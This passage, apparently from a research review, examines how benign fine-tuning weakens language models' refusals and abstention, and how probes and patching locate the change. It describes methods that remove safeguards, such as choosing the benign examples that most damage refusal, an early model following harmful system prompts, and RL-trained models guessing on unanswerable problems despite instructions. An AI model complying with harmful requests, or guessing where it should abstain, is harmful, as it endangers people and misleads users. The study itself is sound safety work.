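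The clearest numbers come from training GPT-3.5 on two versions of PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical tasks. Neither version contained refusals. After training on the usual format, GPT-3.5 complied with 0.19% of harmful instructions (1 of 520). After training on the reworded version, which didn't mention obedience, it complied with 29%.

This fits the larger comparison, where the three instruction datasets caused most of the damage. It also explains why Code-Alpaca belongs with Alpaca and Dolly. Programming is as narrow a subject as maths, so a dataset doesn't seem to need varied topics to cause this damage.

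The PIQA result is harder to interpret because Eiras and colleagues seem to have put the harmful test requests into the same format as the training data. A model that has learned to complete quiz items may treat a harmful request in that format as another quiz item, and its answer may be unhelpful without really being a refusal. The gap between 0.19% and 29% may therefore exaggerate how much better the usual format preserved refusals. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same harmful requests in its ordinary chat template, and they still found a large gap between instructions and questions.

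### Why form would matter

Harmful test requests are mostly instructions, so in form they look more like Alpaca's requests than like maths problems. Under the spillover formula from the previous section, this similarity would make training on harmless instructions carry over to harmful requests more strongly than training on maths problems would.

For example, a list opening such as "1." could start the answer to almost any request for advice, harmless or harmful. If training makes that opening more probable for all requests, it competes with "I can't" when a request is harmful. The opening of a worked maths solution usually refers to the people and quantities in the problem, so it would make no sense as the start of an answer about fraud. He and colleagues suggested a similar explanation, citing research that found safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

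They also had a more general way of finding the examples that matter. Every training example has a gradient $g$, which determines how training on it changes the weights. If two examples have gradients that point in similar directions, training on one also makes the reply in the other more probable. He and colleagues calculated an average gradient $g_{\text{harm}}$ for harmful answers to a few harmful requests, and another, $g_{\text{refuse}}$, for safe replies to the same requests. After one small training step with learning rate $\eta$, the balance between the two replies changes by approximately

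$$\Delta \log \frac{p(\text{harmful answer})}{p(\text{refusal})} \approx \eta\,(g \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g \cdot g_{\text{refuse}}).$$

Training on the 100 Alpaca examples that ranked highest by the difference in brackets led to harmful compliance of 67%, about the same as training on 100 explicitly harmful examples (66%). Training on the 100 lowest-ranked examples led to only 4%. Almost half of the 100 highest-ranked examples asked for a list.

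When the researchers left out the refusal term and ranked examples only by their similarity to harmful answers, the ranking stopped working. Training on the top 100 examples led to 47%, and training on the bottom 100 led to 53%. We should expect this if refusal depends on the margin between two competing openings.

The gradients of random Alpaca examples pointed slightly away from those of harmful answers, so a single step of training on them should have made harmful answers slightly less probable. But after the full training run, compliance with harmful requests still rose to 13%. Either refusals lost even more probability than harmful answers did, or the one-step approximation became inaccurate over the full run.

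The ranking reflects the examples themselves, not just the model used to choose them. Examples that He and colleagues chose using Llama-2-7B-Chat also did more damage than random ones to Llama-3-8B (43% versus 26%) and Gemma-7B (49% versus 34%).

### Very short answers

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, looked for benign examples that damage safety without comparing them to harmful ones. They reasoned that a safety-trained model handles typical requests within familiar bounds, and that unusual examples might push it outside them. They measured how unusual an example is by the size of its gradient, which is large when training on the example would change the model a lot.

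Further training on the 100 most unusual examples in Alpaca and Dolly weakened Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals much more than training on 100 random ones. But over 90% of the unusual examples had extremely short answers. When the researchers then selected examples purely by length, answers of fewer than four tokens were especially damaging.

This is probably because the training loss covers every token in a reply, and a refusal would begin in the first few. Those tokens are a small part of a 100-token reply but all of a three-token one, so short answers concentrate the training on them. Short answers also teach the model to be brief, so its replies to harmful requests were often only a word or two and had little practical use.

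Guan and colleagues then adjusted their measure to favour longer answers, and training on the examples selected this way made the model's replies even more harmful. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The original model averaged 1.18. The average was 1.13 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, 1.38 after training on the full filtered dataset, and 3.47 after training on the 100 selected examples. Short answers are evidently not the only training data that can weaken refusal.

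Short answers don't always have this effect either. Eiras and colleagues trained models on true-or-false questions, which in their simplest version have one-word answers, and refusals stayed intact. The examples that Guan and colleagues studied came from instruction datasets, where even a short answer is a reply to an instruction. If form matters as the rewording experiments suggest, training a model to give a one-word reply to "Name a fruit" should make it more likely to comply with harmful instructions than training it to answer "True" to a quiz question. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

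### The disagreement about maths

None of these explanations fully accounts for the results on maths problems. In a study by He and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 41% of harmful requests after training on 100 random GSM8K problems, three times the rate after training on random Alpaca examples. Eiras and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K and measured 0%, using harmful requests from the same source. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* also reports damage from GSM8K in Llama 2-Chat, while Cao and colleagues found it in one of their eight models.

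Chance probably explains some of this, because the five GSM8K runs by He and colleagues varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. The training also differed. He and colleagues made five passes over 100 problems, while Eiras and colleagues made one pass over the full set of about 7,500. The test format that may have made the PIQA result look better than it was could have had the same effect here.

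He et al. found that even within GSM8K, the choice of problems mattered. Training on the 100 problems that their gradient ranking placed highest led to 53% harmful compliance, compared with 19% for the lowest 100. The model's accuracy at maths was similar after both, at 21% and 19%. Maths data therefore can't be classed as simply safe or dangerous, because the results for any one dataset depend on the model, the sample and the training procedure.

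### Training settings

The learning rate has a consistent effect across several studies. Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for Llama 2 in their main experiments, then repeated the Alpaca training with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, so fewer examples contributed to each update. Both changes generally increased harmful compliance. The researchers suggest this is because larger and less stable updates move the model further from its safety training.

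The effect of making more passes over the data is less clear. Qi and colleagues found slightly less harm after five passes than after one, whereas *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* found that harm generally increased with more passes.

Careful training settings may prevent some of the damage to refusals. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) supports this for forgetting in general. With suitable settings, its models improved on a new task about as much as before and lost little or nothing elsewhere. Larger models still needed carefully chosen settings. The study did not measure refusals, though, and a model could keep its other abilities while its refusals weakened.

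Training settings can't explain the difference between instructions and maths problems in the comparison by Cao and colleagues, because every LoRA run used the same ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) separates the effects of settings and data more directly. It divided Dolly into five groups by how much each example seemed likely to weaken safety, then trained Qwen3-8B on each group at several learning rates. Lower rates weakened safety less, but the groups ranked in the same order of harm at every rate. The settings seem to control how strongly the data affect refusals, while the data seem to determine whether refusals increase or decrease and how easily they change.

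### Similarity to the original safety data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed that refusals are most fragile when the new data resemble the data that first taught the model to refuse. To test this, they needed to know exactly what the safety training contained. Companies rarely publish that, so the researchers built their own chat models from the base versions of Llama 2, which have had no chat or safety training. They used 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to 7,700 harmful prompts with responses from Meta's safety-trained model.

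Safety training usually lasted better through later training when its examples did not closely resemble the later dataset, according to the model's internal representations. With 5,000 safety examples, the 7B model trained on Alpaca gave unsafe replies to 45% of harmful requests when the safety data were similar to Alpaca and 40% when they were dissimilar. The biggest gap, 80% against 70%, came from training the 13B model to summarise chat conversations.

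These differences are modest. A five-point gap is no bigger than the typical spread between random seeds in Cao and colleagues' runs, and Hsiung and colleagues' results table doesn't report the spread between runs. With only 1,000 safety examples, the order on Alpaca changed, and randomly chosen safety data did worst at 56%. The evidence that similarity matters is much weaker than the evidence that instruction format matters, where rewording the same material changed harmful compliance by tens of points.

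The summarising results also suggest that training on a narrow task can make a model less safe. Training on summaries of chat conversations, a task far from open-ended advice, raised unsafe replies from 3% to 30% in the 7B model with the full safety data, and from 9% to 53% in the 13B model. These home-made models had much simpler safety training than commercial ones, so their refusals may have been easier to weaken.

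### When the refusals were never there

Every model discussed so far had learned to refuse before someone trained it further. Developers can also leave refusals out of the original chat training, as Anthropic did by accident while developing Claude Opus 4, a large model released in May 2025.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4 often followed harmful instructions in the developer's system prompt, according to the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the models. Anthropic then discovered that it had left out a fine-tuning dataset it had prepared for the model. No other fine-tuning dataset contained harmful system prompts, so the fine-tuning data it did use had no examples of how to respond to them.

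The training data contained no refusals of harmful instructions in a developer's system prompt. The model had presumably seen many refusals of harmful requests from users, but these did not carry over reliably to system prompts. An assistant that has learned to follow harmless system prompts, and has never seen one it should reject, has learned little that would make it treat a harmful one differently.

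Anthropic did not think the missing dataset was the only cause, because some of its earlier models had trained on that data and still showed similar behaviour to some extent. The company tried to compensate in later fine-tuning, but the omission had interacted with other parts of training in subtle ways, and Anthropic needed several rounds of changes before it considered the problem largely fixed. It did not publish a comparison between two otherwise identical models, one trained with the dataset and one without, so the size of the effect is unknown.

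Hsiung and colleagues made such a comparison on a much smaller scale. They trained some of their Llama 2 models on the 52,000 ordinary conversations alone and others on the same conversations plus safety data.

| Safety examples in the original mix | Unsafe replies, 7B model | Unsafe replies, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 71% |
| 1,000, chosen at random | 22% | 29% |
| 5,000, chosen at random | 7% | 11% |
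| All 7,700 | 3% | 9% |

Leaving out the safety data barely changed the models' general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation quality from 1 to 10, the 7B model scored 6.9 without the safety data and 6.7 with all of it. The 13B model scored 7.5 without it and 7.6 with all of it. A developer who checked only the quality of ordinary conversations would not have noticed that the safety data was missing.

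The removed examples contained both the harmful requests and the safe replies, so the comparison measures their combined contribution. It shows how much a model's refusals depend on direct teaching. How easily later training weakens those refusals is a separate question, but the two are connected. After training on Alpaca, the 7B model with all the safety data gave unsafe replies to 32% of harmful requests, while models with 5,000 randomly chosen safety examples did so for 41%.

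More surprisingly, training on Alpaca lowered the rate of unsafe replies in the models without safety data, from 63% to 55% in the 7B model and from 71% to 50% in the 13B model, even though it weakened refusals in the safety-trained models. If Alpaca simply taught models to answer everything, unsafe replies should have become more common in both groups. The few refusals in Alpaca may have taught something to models that had hardly seen any. Alternatively, Alpaca's shorter, plainer answers may have left less harmful detail for the classifier to detect. Hsiung and colleagues did not separate these two explanations.

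## Has the model lost the ability to recognise harm?

When further training weakens a model's refusals, the model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. We can't determine which from the refusal rate, because both would produce the same replies. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that forgetting might be a cause, but didn't test it.

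If training erased the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests, the two kinds of request should produce more similar activations than before, especially in the models that lost the most refusals. Restoring refusals would then require teaching the distinction again. If the distinction survived, the activations should stay as far apart as before, and the change should appear somewhere closer to the answer. A few reminders might then be enough to restore refusals.

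### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer the token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that we can treat as a point in space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the hidden states for harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones. In each of 13 open chat models, they found one such difference that controlled refusal. Adding this "refusal direction" to a model's hidden states made the model refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

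Safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so this subtraction mixes harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, they grouped by whether the model refused.

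The difference between harmful and harmless requests at the earlier position gives a "harmfulness direction". Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

To check that the two directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

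"No" is itself a refusal-like word, though, so the refusal direction might make it more likely regardless of whether the model has recognised harm. The researchers largely accept this in replies to readers of their LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. They describe the direction as eliciting the words of a refusal, and call this more shallow than a true decision to decline.

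### How the frozen probes work

Cao and colleagues used these two positions to find out what changed in their 138 fine-tuned models. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations.

The researchers fitted probes to each chat model before fine-tuning, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, with a separate probe for each layer and position. A probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, with weights chosen so that harmful requests get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. The researchers then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions of each model, using 288 new requests of each kind.

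A probe fitted to the original model and then frozen tests whether the fine-tuned model still represents the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in the same place. A new probe fitted to the fine-tuned model could find the distinction even if training had moved it somewhere the rest of the model no longer used.

One measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The original models were already at or near 1, and a ranking can stay perfect while the two groups move closer together, so the researchers also measured the distance between the groups:

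$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma},$$

where each $\mu$ is a group's average score and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation within the groups. Dividing the fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the original model's gives the share of the separation that remains.

### The distinction survives in the request but shrinks before the answer

At the request's last token, the frozen probes had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model, and 97% to 113% of the original separation remained. This includes the copy of Ministral-8B that complied with 92% of harmful requests, where any loss of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests should have been clearest.

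At the template's last token, the models whose refusals had weakened (harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points) kept a median of 0.38 of the original separation, while the others kept 0.87. The table shows the median shares for this test and three variations.

| Probe | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal held | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
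| Frozen, for harmfulness | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Fitted again to each fine-tuned model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen, on requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen, for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The groups move closer because harmful requests shift towards the harmless ones, which stay where they were. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average harmless request and 1 is its average harmful one, the bank-robbery request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 at the template's last token after Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Alpaca. After training on the maths problems instead, it was still 1.01.

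Across all 138 models, those whose harmful compliance rose more kept less separation at this token, with a rank correlation of −0.87. The correlation also holds within each model family member, ranging from −0.93 to −0.69. OLMo-2-13B, the only model that the maths problems made less likely to refuse, also fits this pattern. After that training it kept only 0.20 to 0.23 of its separation, the lowest of any LoRA run. The maths problems therefore seem to have caused the same internal change in OLMo that instructions caused in other models, although this doesn't explain why OLMo was vulnerable to them.

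The drift also helps to predict which requests a model will answer. In the models with weakened refusals, the median position at the template's last token was 0.39 for the harmful requests they answered and 0.62 for those they still refused. The original model's scores for the same requests predicted the outcome much less well, so the answered requests weren't mainly ones that had been borderline for the original model.

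Most of the drift happens early in training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the median remaining separation had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final value of 0.45. By then, harmful compliance had risen less than half as much as it eventually would. This fits the earlier point that training can greatly reduce a greedy model's margin before its replies change.

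### What the probes leave open

Some of the harmfulness probe's drop in accuracy at the template's last token has nothing to do with harm, because the length probe, which tests whether a request is long or short, also became less accurate there after every fine-tuning run. But the harmfulness probe's accuracy fell less than the length probe's in models that kept their refusals, and much more in models that didn't, so general disruption from fine-tuning can't explain the whole pattern.

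Where refusals had weakened, refitting the probe raised the median separation from 0.38 to 0.67, so some of the information had only moved. The new probe could not recover the rest. The model therefore did forget, in the narrower sense that less of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests reaches the point where the answer begins.

The near-perfect results at the request also depend partly on the test set. Cao and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which may differ in style as well as in harm. With requests from other collections, the probes were weaker even in the original models, and the fine-tuned models with weakened refusals kept 0.84 of the separation at the request. The old threshold had caught at least 97% of the familiar harmful requests there, but it caught only 27–51% of the unfamiliar ones in the original models. On this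 evidence, the fine-tuned models seem to have kept most, though not all, of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

The model's remaining ability to recognise harm may also be weak evidence about its safety training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that three base models with no safety training separated harmful and harmless prompts almost as well as their safety-trained counterparts. Models probably learn most of this distinction in pretraining, and a few hundred steps of training on everyday instructions would have to undo a lot of pretraining to erase it.

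A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fitted new probes to three models after training them on explicitly harmful examples, and the probes still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, with AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers. But in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) asked models directly whether harmful requests broke safety policy, and the models' judgements collapsed after supervised training of that kind. A model can evidently keep the information but lose the ability to report it. Cao and colleagues did not ask their models for such judgements, so we don't know whether the bank-robbery copy would still call the request harmful.

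The correlation also does not show that the drift causes the weaker refusals. Training on new answers changes how the model starts its replies, and that change could cause both. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

### A hundred everyday examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Guo and colleagues who studied verbs, tried to identify the cause. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, they argue that benign fine-tuning leaves a model's representation of harm in place but disrupts the "routing" that turns it into a refusal.

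The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a similar model from Alibaba, on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the replies to harmful requests were unsafe. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and averaged the results over two random seeds.

| Training | Llama, unsafe replies | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, unsafe replies | Qwen, MMLU |
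|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6 | 7.3% | 74.3 |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0 | 63.6% | 69.7 |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0 | 57.9% | 50.6 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2 | 4.5% | 74.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3 | 9.1% | 71.7 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples was enough to make Llama answer most harmful requests unsafely. LoRA training on 100 examples did no damage to either standard model, but training on 5,000 considerably damaged Llama. Cao and colleagues similarly found that LoRA training on 1,600 instruction examples weakened Llama's refusals.

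Extra safety training beforehand didn't reliably help. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on 256 additional safety examples and another on about 10,000, which brought unsafe replies down to 0% in both. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the rates rose to 85.7% and 59.6%. Even with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, they rose to 24.5% and 11.0%, although LoRA had not made the standard model less safe.

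They also tested the gradient ranking that He and colleagues had used to find damaging examples. After training on the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples, which should have been the safest, the standard Llama model still gave unsafe replies to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on a random 100. He and colleagues had measured only 4% for the lowest-ranked examples in Llama 2. The choice of examples still affected the newer model's safety, but avoiding the worst ones was far from enough to protect it.

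### Did other abilities survive?

Guo and colleagues say that 100 examples degrade general usefulness only mildly, and they take this as evidence against a general loss of knowledge. Their results support this for Qwen, which lost 4.6 points on MMLU, but not for Llama, which lost 13.6. Guessing on a four-option exam scores about 25, so Llama lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0, barely better than chance. On a separate test of science questions, a copy of Llama trained on such questions also fell from 90.9% to 77.4% after 100 Alpaca examples.

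The researchers accept that catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities, probably contributes at 5,000 examples. Llama's exam scores suggest that it starts earlier under full fine-tuning. Like a refusal rate, though, an exam score can fall when a model still has the relevant knowledge but no longer uses it.

Damage on this scale also makes unsafe replies harder to count. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated judge labelled many meaningless one-character replies as unsafe. The replies came from a model trained on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers expect few such errors after training on Alpaca. The 71.2% for the badly damaged Llama model still deserves more caution than the 75.4% after 100 examples.

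Refusals and general knowledge don't decline together. LoRA training on 5,000 examples raised Llama's unsafe replies by almost 39 points but lowered its MMLU score by only 3. With full training, going from 100 to 5,000 examples lowered the MMLU score by another 27 points, while unsafe replies became slightly less common. If general forgetting caused both declines, we would expect them to track each other much more closely.

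### Reading the reply as it forms

To see how refusals failed, Guo and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. It takes the hidden state after each layer and converts it into token scores as if that layer were the last. They compared the highest score among a set of refusal tokens $\mathcal{R}$ with the highest among a set of compliance tokens $\mathcal{C}$. The margin after layer $\ell$ is

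$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in \mathcal{R}} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_\ell(t),$$

and a positive margin means that refusal leads.

The test used the copy of Llama with about 10,000 extra safety examples. Before the Alpaca training, the refusal score rose through the late layers and overtook the compliance score. Afterwards the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so on average the refusal score never overtook it. This resembles the earlier example with two openings, where a higher score for answering was enough to prevent a refusal even though the refusal score had not dropped.

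Next they tested causation with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one model into another while both process the same prompt. They copied states from the model before Alpaca training into the model after it, one layer at a time, at the position where the reply begins. They measured how much of the lost margin each patch restored:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{after}}}{m_{\text{before}} - m_{\text{after}}}.$$

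Patching the final layer restored 96.9%, and the researchers concluded that the final layer's computation is the dominant cause of the change.

That figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. After the final layer, the model only converts the hidden state into token scores, so copying in the old model's final state brings along almost everything that determines its first token, wherever in the network that was computed. The patch would restore nearly all of the margin even if the damage had begun in the middle layers. For this reason, Lee and colleagues use a last-layer patch only as the ceiling for their measurements.

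Patches at earlier layers restored less refusal than patches at later ones, so the fine-tuned model's later layers must play some part in preventing refusal. But the probes show that the change begins before the output. Among the models Cao and colleagues tested, those with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

Guo and colleagues have a further argument for the final layers, based on how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For a small change $\Delta\theta$, the shift in the model's replies to harmful requests is roughly

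$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix. Its largest eigenvalue, which they call sharpness, gives the effect of a change in the most sensitive direction. They estimated $F$ from the gradients of refusals. After 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness in one part of the last layer had grown 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

Some of that growth in sharpness would probably follow from any weakening of refusal. The gradient for a reply is larger when the model gives the reply a lower probability. If the chance of a refusal opening falls from 95% to 27%, the upward push on its logit grows from 0.05 to 0.73, and the Fisher matrix depends on the square of the gradient. High sharpness after training could therefore be a result of the lost refusals instead of their cause. This wouldn't explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle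 layers, so the location of the change may still be informative.

### Ten examples bring refusals back

Guo and colleagues trained models on 100 Alpaca examples, which weakened their refusals. Training the models on just 10 safety examples then reduced unsafe replies to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

General knowledge did not recover when the refusals returned. In the two copies of Llama with extra safety training, scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had dropped to 30.6 and 27.6 after full training on 5,000 examples. Once the refusals had returned, the scores were 32.7 and 28.1. The losses of exam performance and refusals therefore had different causes, or at least the refusals could return without exam performance recovering.

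The researchers also restored some refusals without any training, by starting the reply with words such as "I'm sorry". In the copy of Llama with 256 extra safety examples, unsafe replies fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, and in the copy with about 10,000 they fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. They argue that a fixed opening contains no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. But "I'm sorry" usually leads to a refusal in ordinary text too, and a model could continue it that way without recognising any harm. Testing the same opening on harmless requests would have helped to show whether the model was recognising harm or only continuing the phrase.

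The 10-example result has a similar gap, because Guo and colleagues did not test the repaired models for over-refusal. A model that had learned to refuse nearly everything would also give 0% unsafe replies, and its MMLU score might not reveal the problem, because a multiple-choice exam gives little opportunity to refuse. The probes make it plausible that the repaired models refuse selectively, since the distinction between harmful and harmless requests was still available for the repair to build on.

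We also don't know how quickly a model that had never learned to refuse would learn from the same 10 examples. If it needed hundreds, the fast recovery would show that much of the original safety training had survived. The 7B model that Hsiung and colleagues built still gave unsafe replies to 22% of harmful requests after 1,000 safety examples. This hints at a large difference, but the comparison is loose because that model's training mix was very different.

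Forgetting what harm looks like is a poor explanation for the weakened refusals, at least in the LoRA runs where models kept most of their other abilities. Training more likely weakened the connection between recognising a harmful request and starting to refuse it. Full fine-tuning causes broader forgetting, and a great deal of it with 5,000 examples, which may make refusals less reliable in ways that these tests miss.

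Quick recovery suggests that this loss is shallow, meaning that a little training can reverse it. It can still be a real change in the model's disposition, because the results don't suggest that the model would recover without further training or a prompt that starts the refusal for it. The original tendency to refuse was shallow in the same sense, since 100 everyday examples displaced it.

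## Does training only on answerable questions teach a model to answer everything?

Further training can weaken abstention as well as refusal, so that a model gives definite answers to questions nobody could answer reliably. The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement fine-tuning on solvable maths problems. Researchers saw a simpler version of the problem years earlier in systems that answered questions about a passage of text.

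### Reading systems that could not abstain

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. The answer to each question is a segment of its passage, so a system could do well by picking the segment that looked most relevant, without checking whether the passage answered the question.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, identified training only on answerable questions as a root cause of unreliable guessing. SQuAD 1.1 had 87,599 training questions, all with answers. For SQuAD 2.0, they paid people to write 53,775 questions that the passages did not answer, each with a tempting wrong answer nearby. One of these questions asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The passage mentions the treaty without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is the tempting wrong answer.

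The best system scored 85.8 on the old test and 66.3 on the new one, on a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with the correct answer. People scored 89.5 on the new test, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. When systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave the tempting answer about half the time.

The system that scored 66.3 had trained on the new unanswerable questions, so the drop of almost 20 points shows that such questions are hard even with examples to learn from. It doesn't measure the effect of leaving them out of training. Unanswerable questions made by a program were easier. When the researchers trained and tested systems on questions paired with the wrong paragraph, the best score was 83.0. With questions altered by swapping names, numbers and opposites, it was 89.6.

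A system that only picks segments of text cannot abstain. The systems in the 2018 tests also estimated the chance that a question had no answer, and abstained when that chance passed a threshold. A chat model doesn't need this addition, because it can write "I don't know" in reply to anything. If it stops doing so, training must have made those words less likely.

### Why guessing pays

Reinforcement fine-tuning on maths typically gives a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore pays even when $p$ is 1%. (Tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty create the same incentive.)

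Reinforcement learning on solvable problems discourages abstaining more directly than anything in supervised fine-tuning, where omitting refusals adds no term to the loss. If the model sometimes solves a problem and sometimes abstains on it, abstaining gets a below-average reward, so training makes it less likely. A solvable problem can still be too hard for a particular model. "I don't know" might then be the most reliable reply, but a lucky guess gets a higher reward.

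Now suppose that a share $u$ of the problems are unanswerable, and that abstaining on those earns 1. If they look no different from the others, the model has to treat all of them alike. Guessing earns $(1-u)p$ on average and abstaining earns $u$, so abstaining pays only if

$$u > (1-u)p, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad u > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

For $p = 0.3$ the threshold is about 23%, so if only 10% of the problems are unanswerable, a model that always abstains earns less than one that always guesses.

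The model can do better than both by looking for the flaw. Suppose it notices a warning sign in 80% of the unanswerable problems and, by mistake, in 5% of the sound ones. About 64% of the problems with a warning sign are unanswerable, far above the 23% threshold, so the model does better by abstaining on them. Of the problems without the sign, only about 2% are unanswerable, so it does better by guessing.

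| Strategy, with 10% unanswerable problems and $p = 0.3$ | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0.10 |
| Always guess | 0.27 |
| Abstain when there is a warning sign | 0.34 |
| Abstain on exactly the unanswerable problems | 0.37 |

A small share of unanswerable problems therefore rewards detecting them more than general caution. But if the model solves fewer than one in nine answerable problems of some type, always abstaining on that type earns more reward than guessing, even when only 10% of the problems are unanswerable. At a 50% share, abstaining beats guessing on any problem where the model can't tell whether it is answerable, unless its answers to answerable problems are always right.

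### Maths problems with something missing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* with about 40,000 competition problems. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to create unanswerable versions of the problems by altering each in one of five ways.

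| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Remove key information | Sponsors pay for each kilometre of a race, but the problem no longer gives its length |
| Make key information vague | A girl has "more than 20" white pebbles instead of 20 |
| Add an impossible condition | A machine produces 30 cans every 0 minutes |
| Ask about something absent | Three children share marbles, and the question is how many a fourth child has |
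| Remove the question | The problem describes two sisters' ages and ends with "How?" |

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 of o3-mini's alterations and judged 87% correct, so up to about one in eight of the counterexamples may have taught the wrong lesson.

Separate runs replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with altered versions. As in the calculation above, a response received a reward of 1 if it correctly answered a sound problem or said "I don't know" to an altered one, and 0 otherwise.

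Training only on answerable problems lowered abstention in all four models. On 600 unanswerable word problems from another dataset, UMWP, the abstention rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 0.30 to 0.08. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the rate instead rose from 0.30 to 0.85.

| Model | Word problems, 0% altered | Word problems, 10% altered | Factual questions, 0% altered | Factual questions, 10% altered |
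|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

With every question, the researchers told all these models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Training on solvable problems evidently taught the models to disregard that instruction. But the figures don't measure how often a model would abstain without the instruction. They also count only that exact phrase as abstaining, so a response that pointed out the missing information and then gave a conditional answer wouldn't count.

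The smallest model hardly recovered at 10%. At 30%, its average abstention rate across the three unanswerable test sets jumped to about 0.9, and its accuracy on solvable problems held up. It could apparently tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones, but needed more counterexamples before it abstained on the unanswerable ones. A 1% share made little difference to any of the models.

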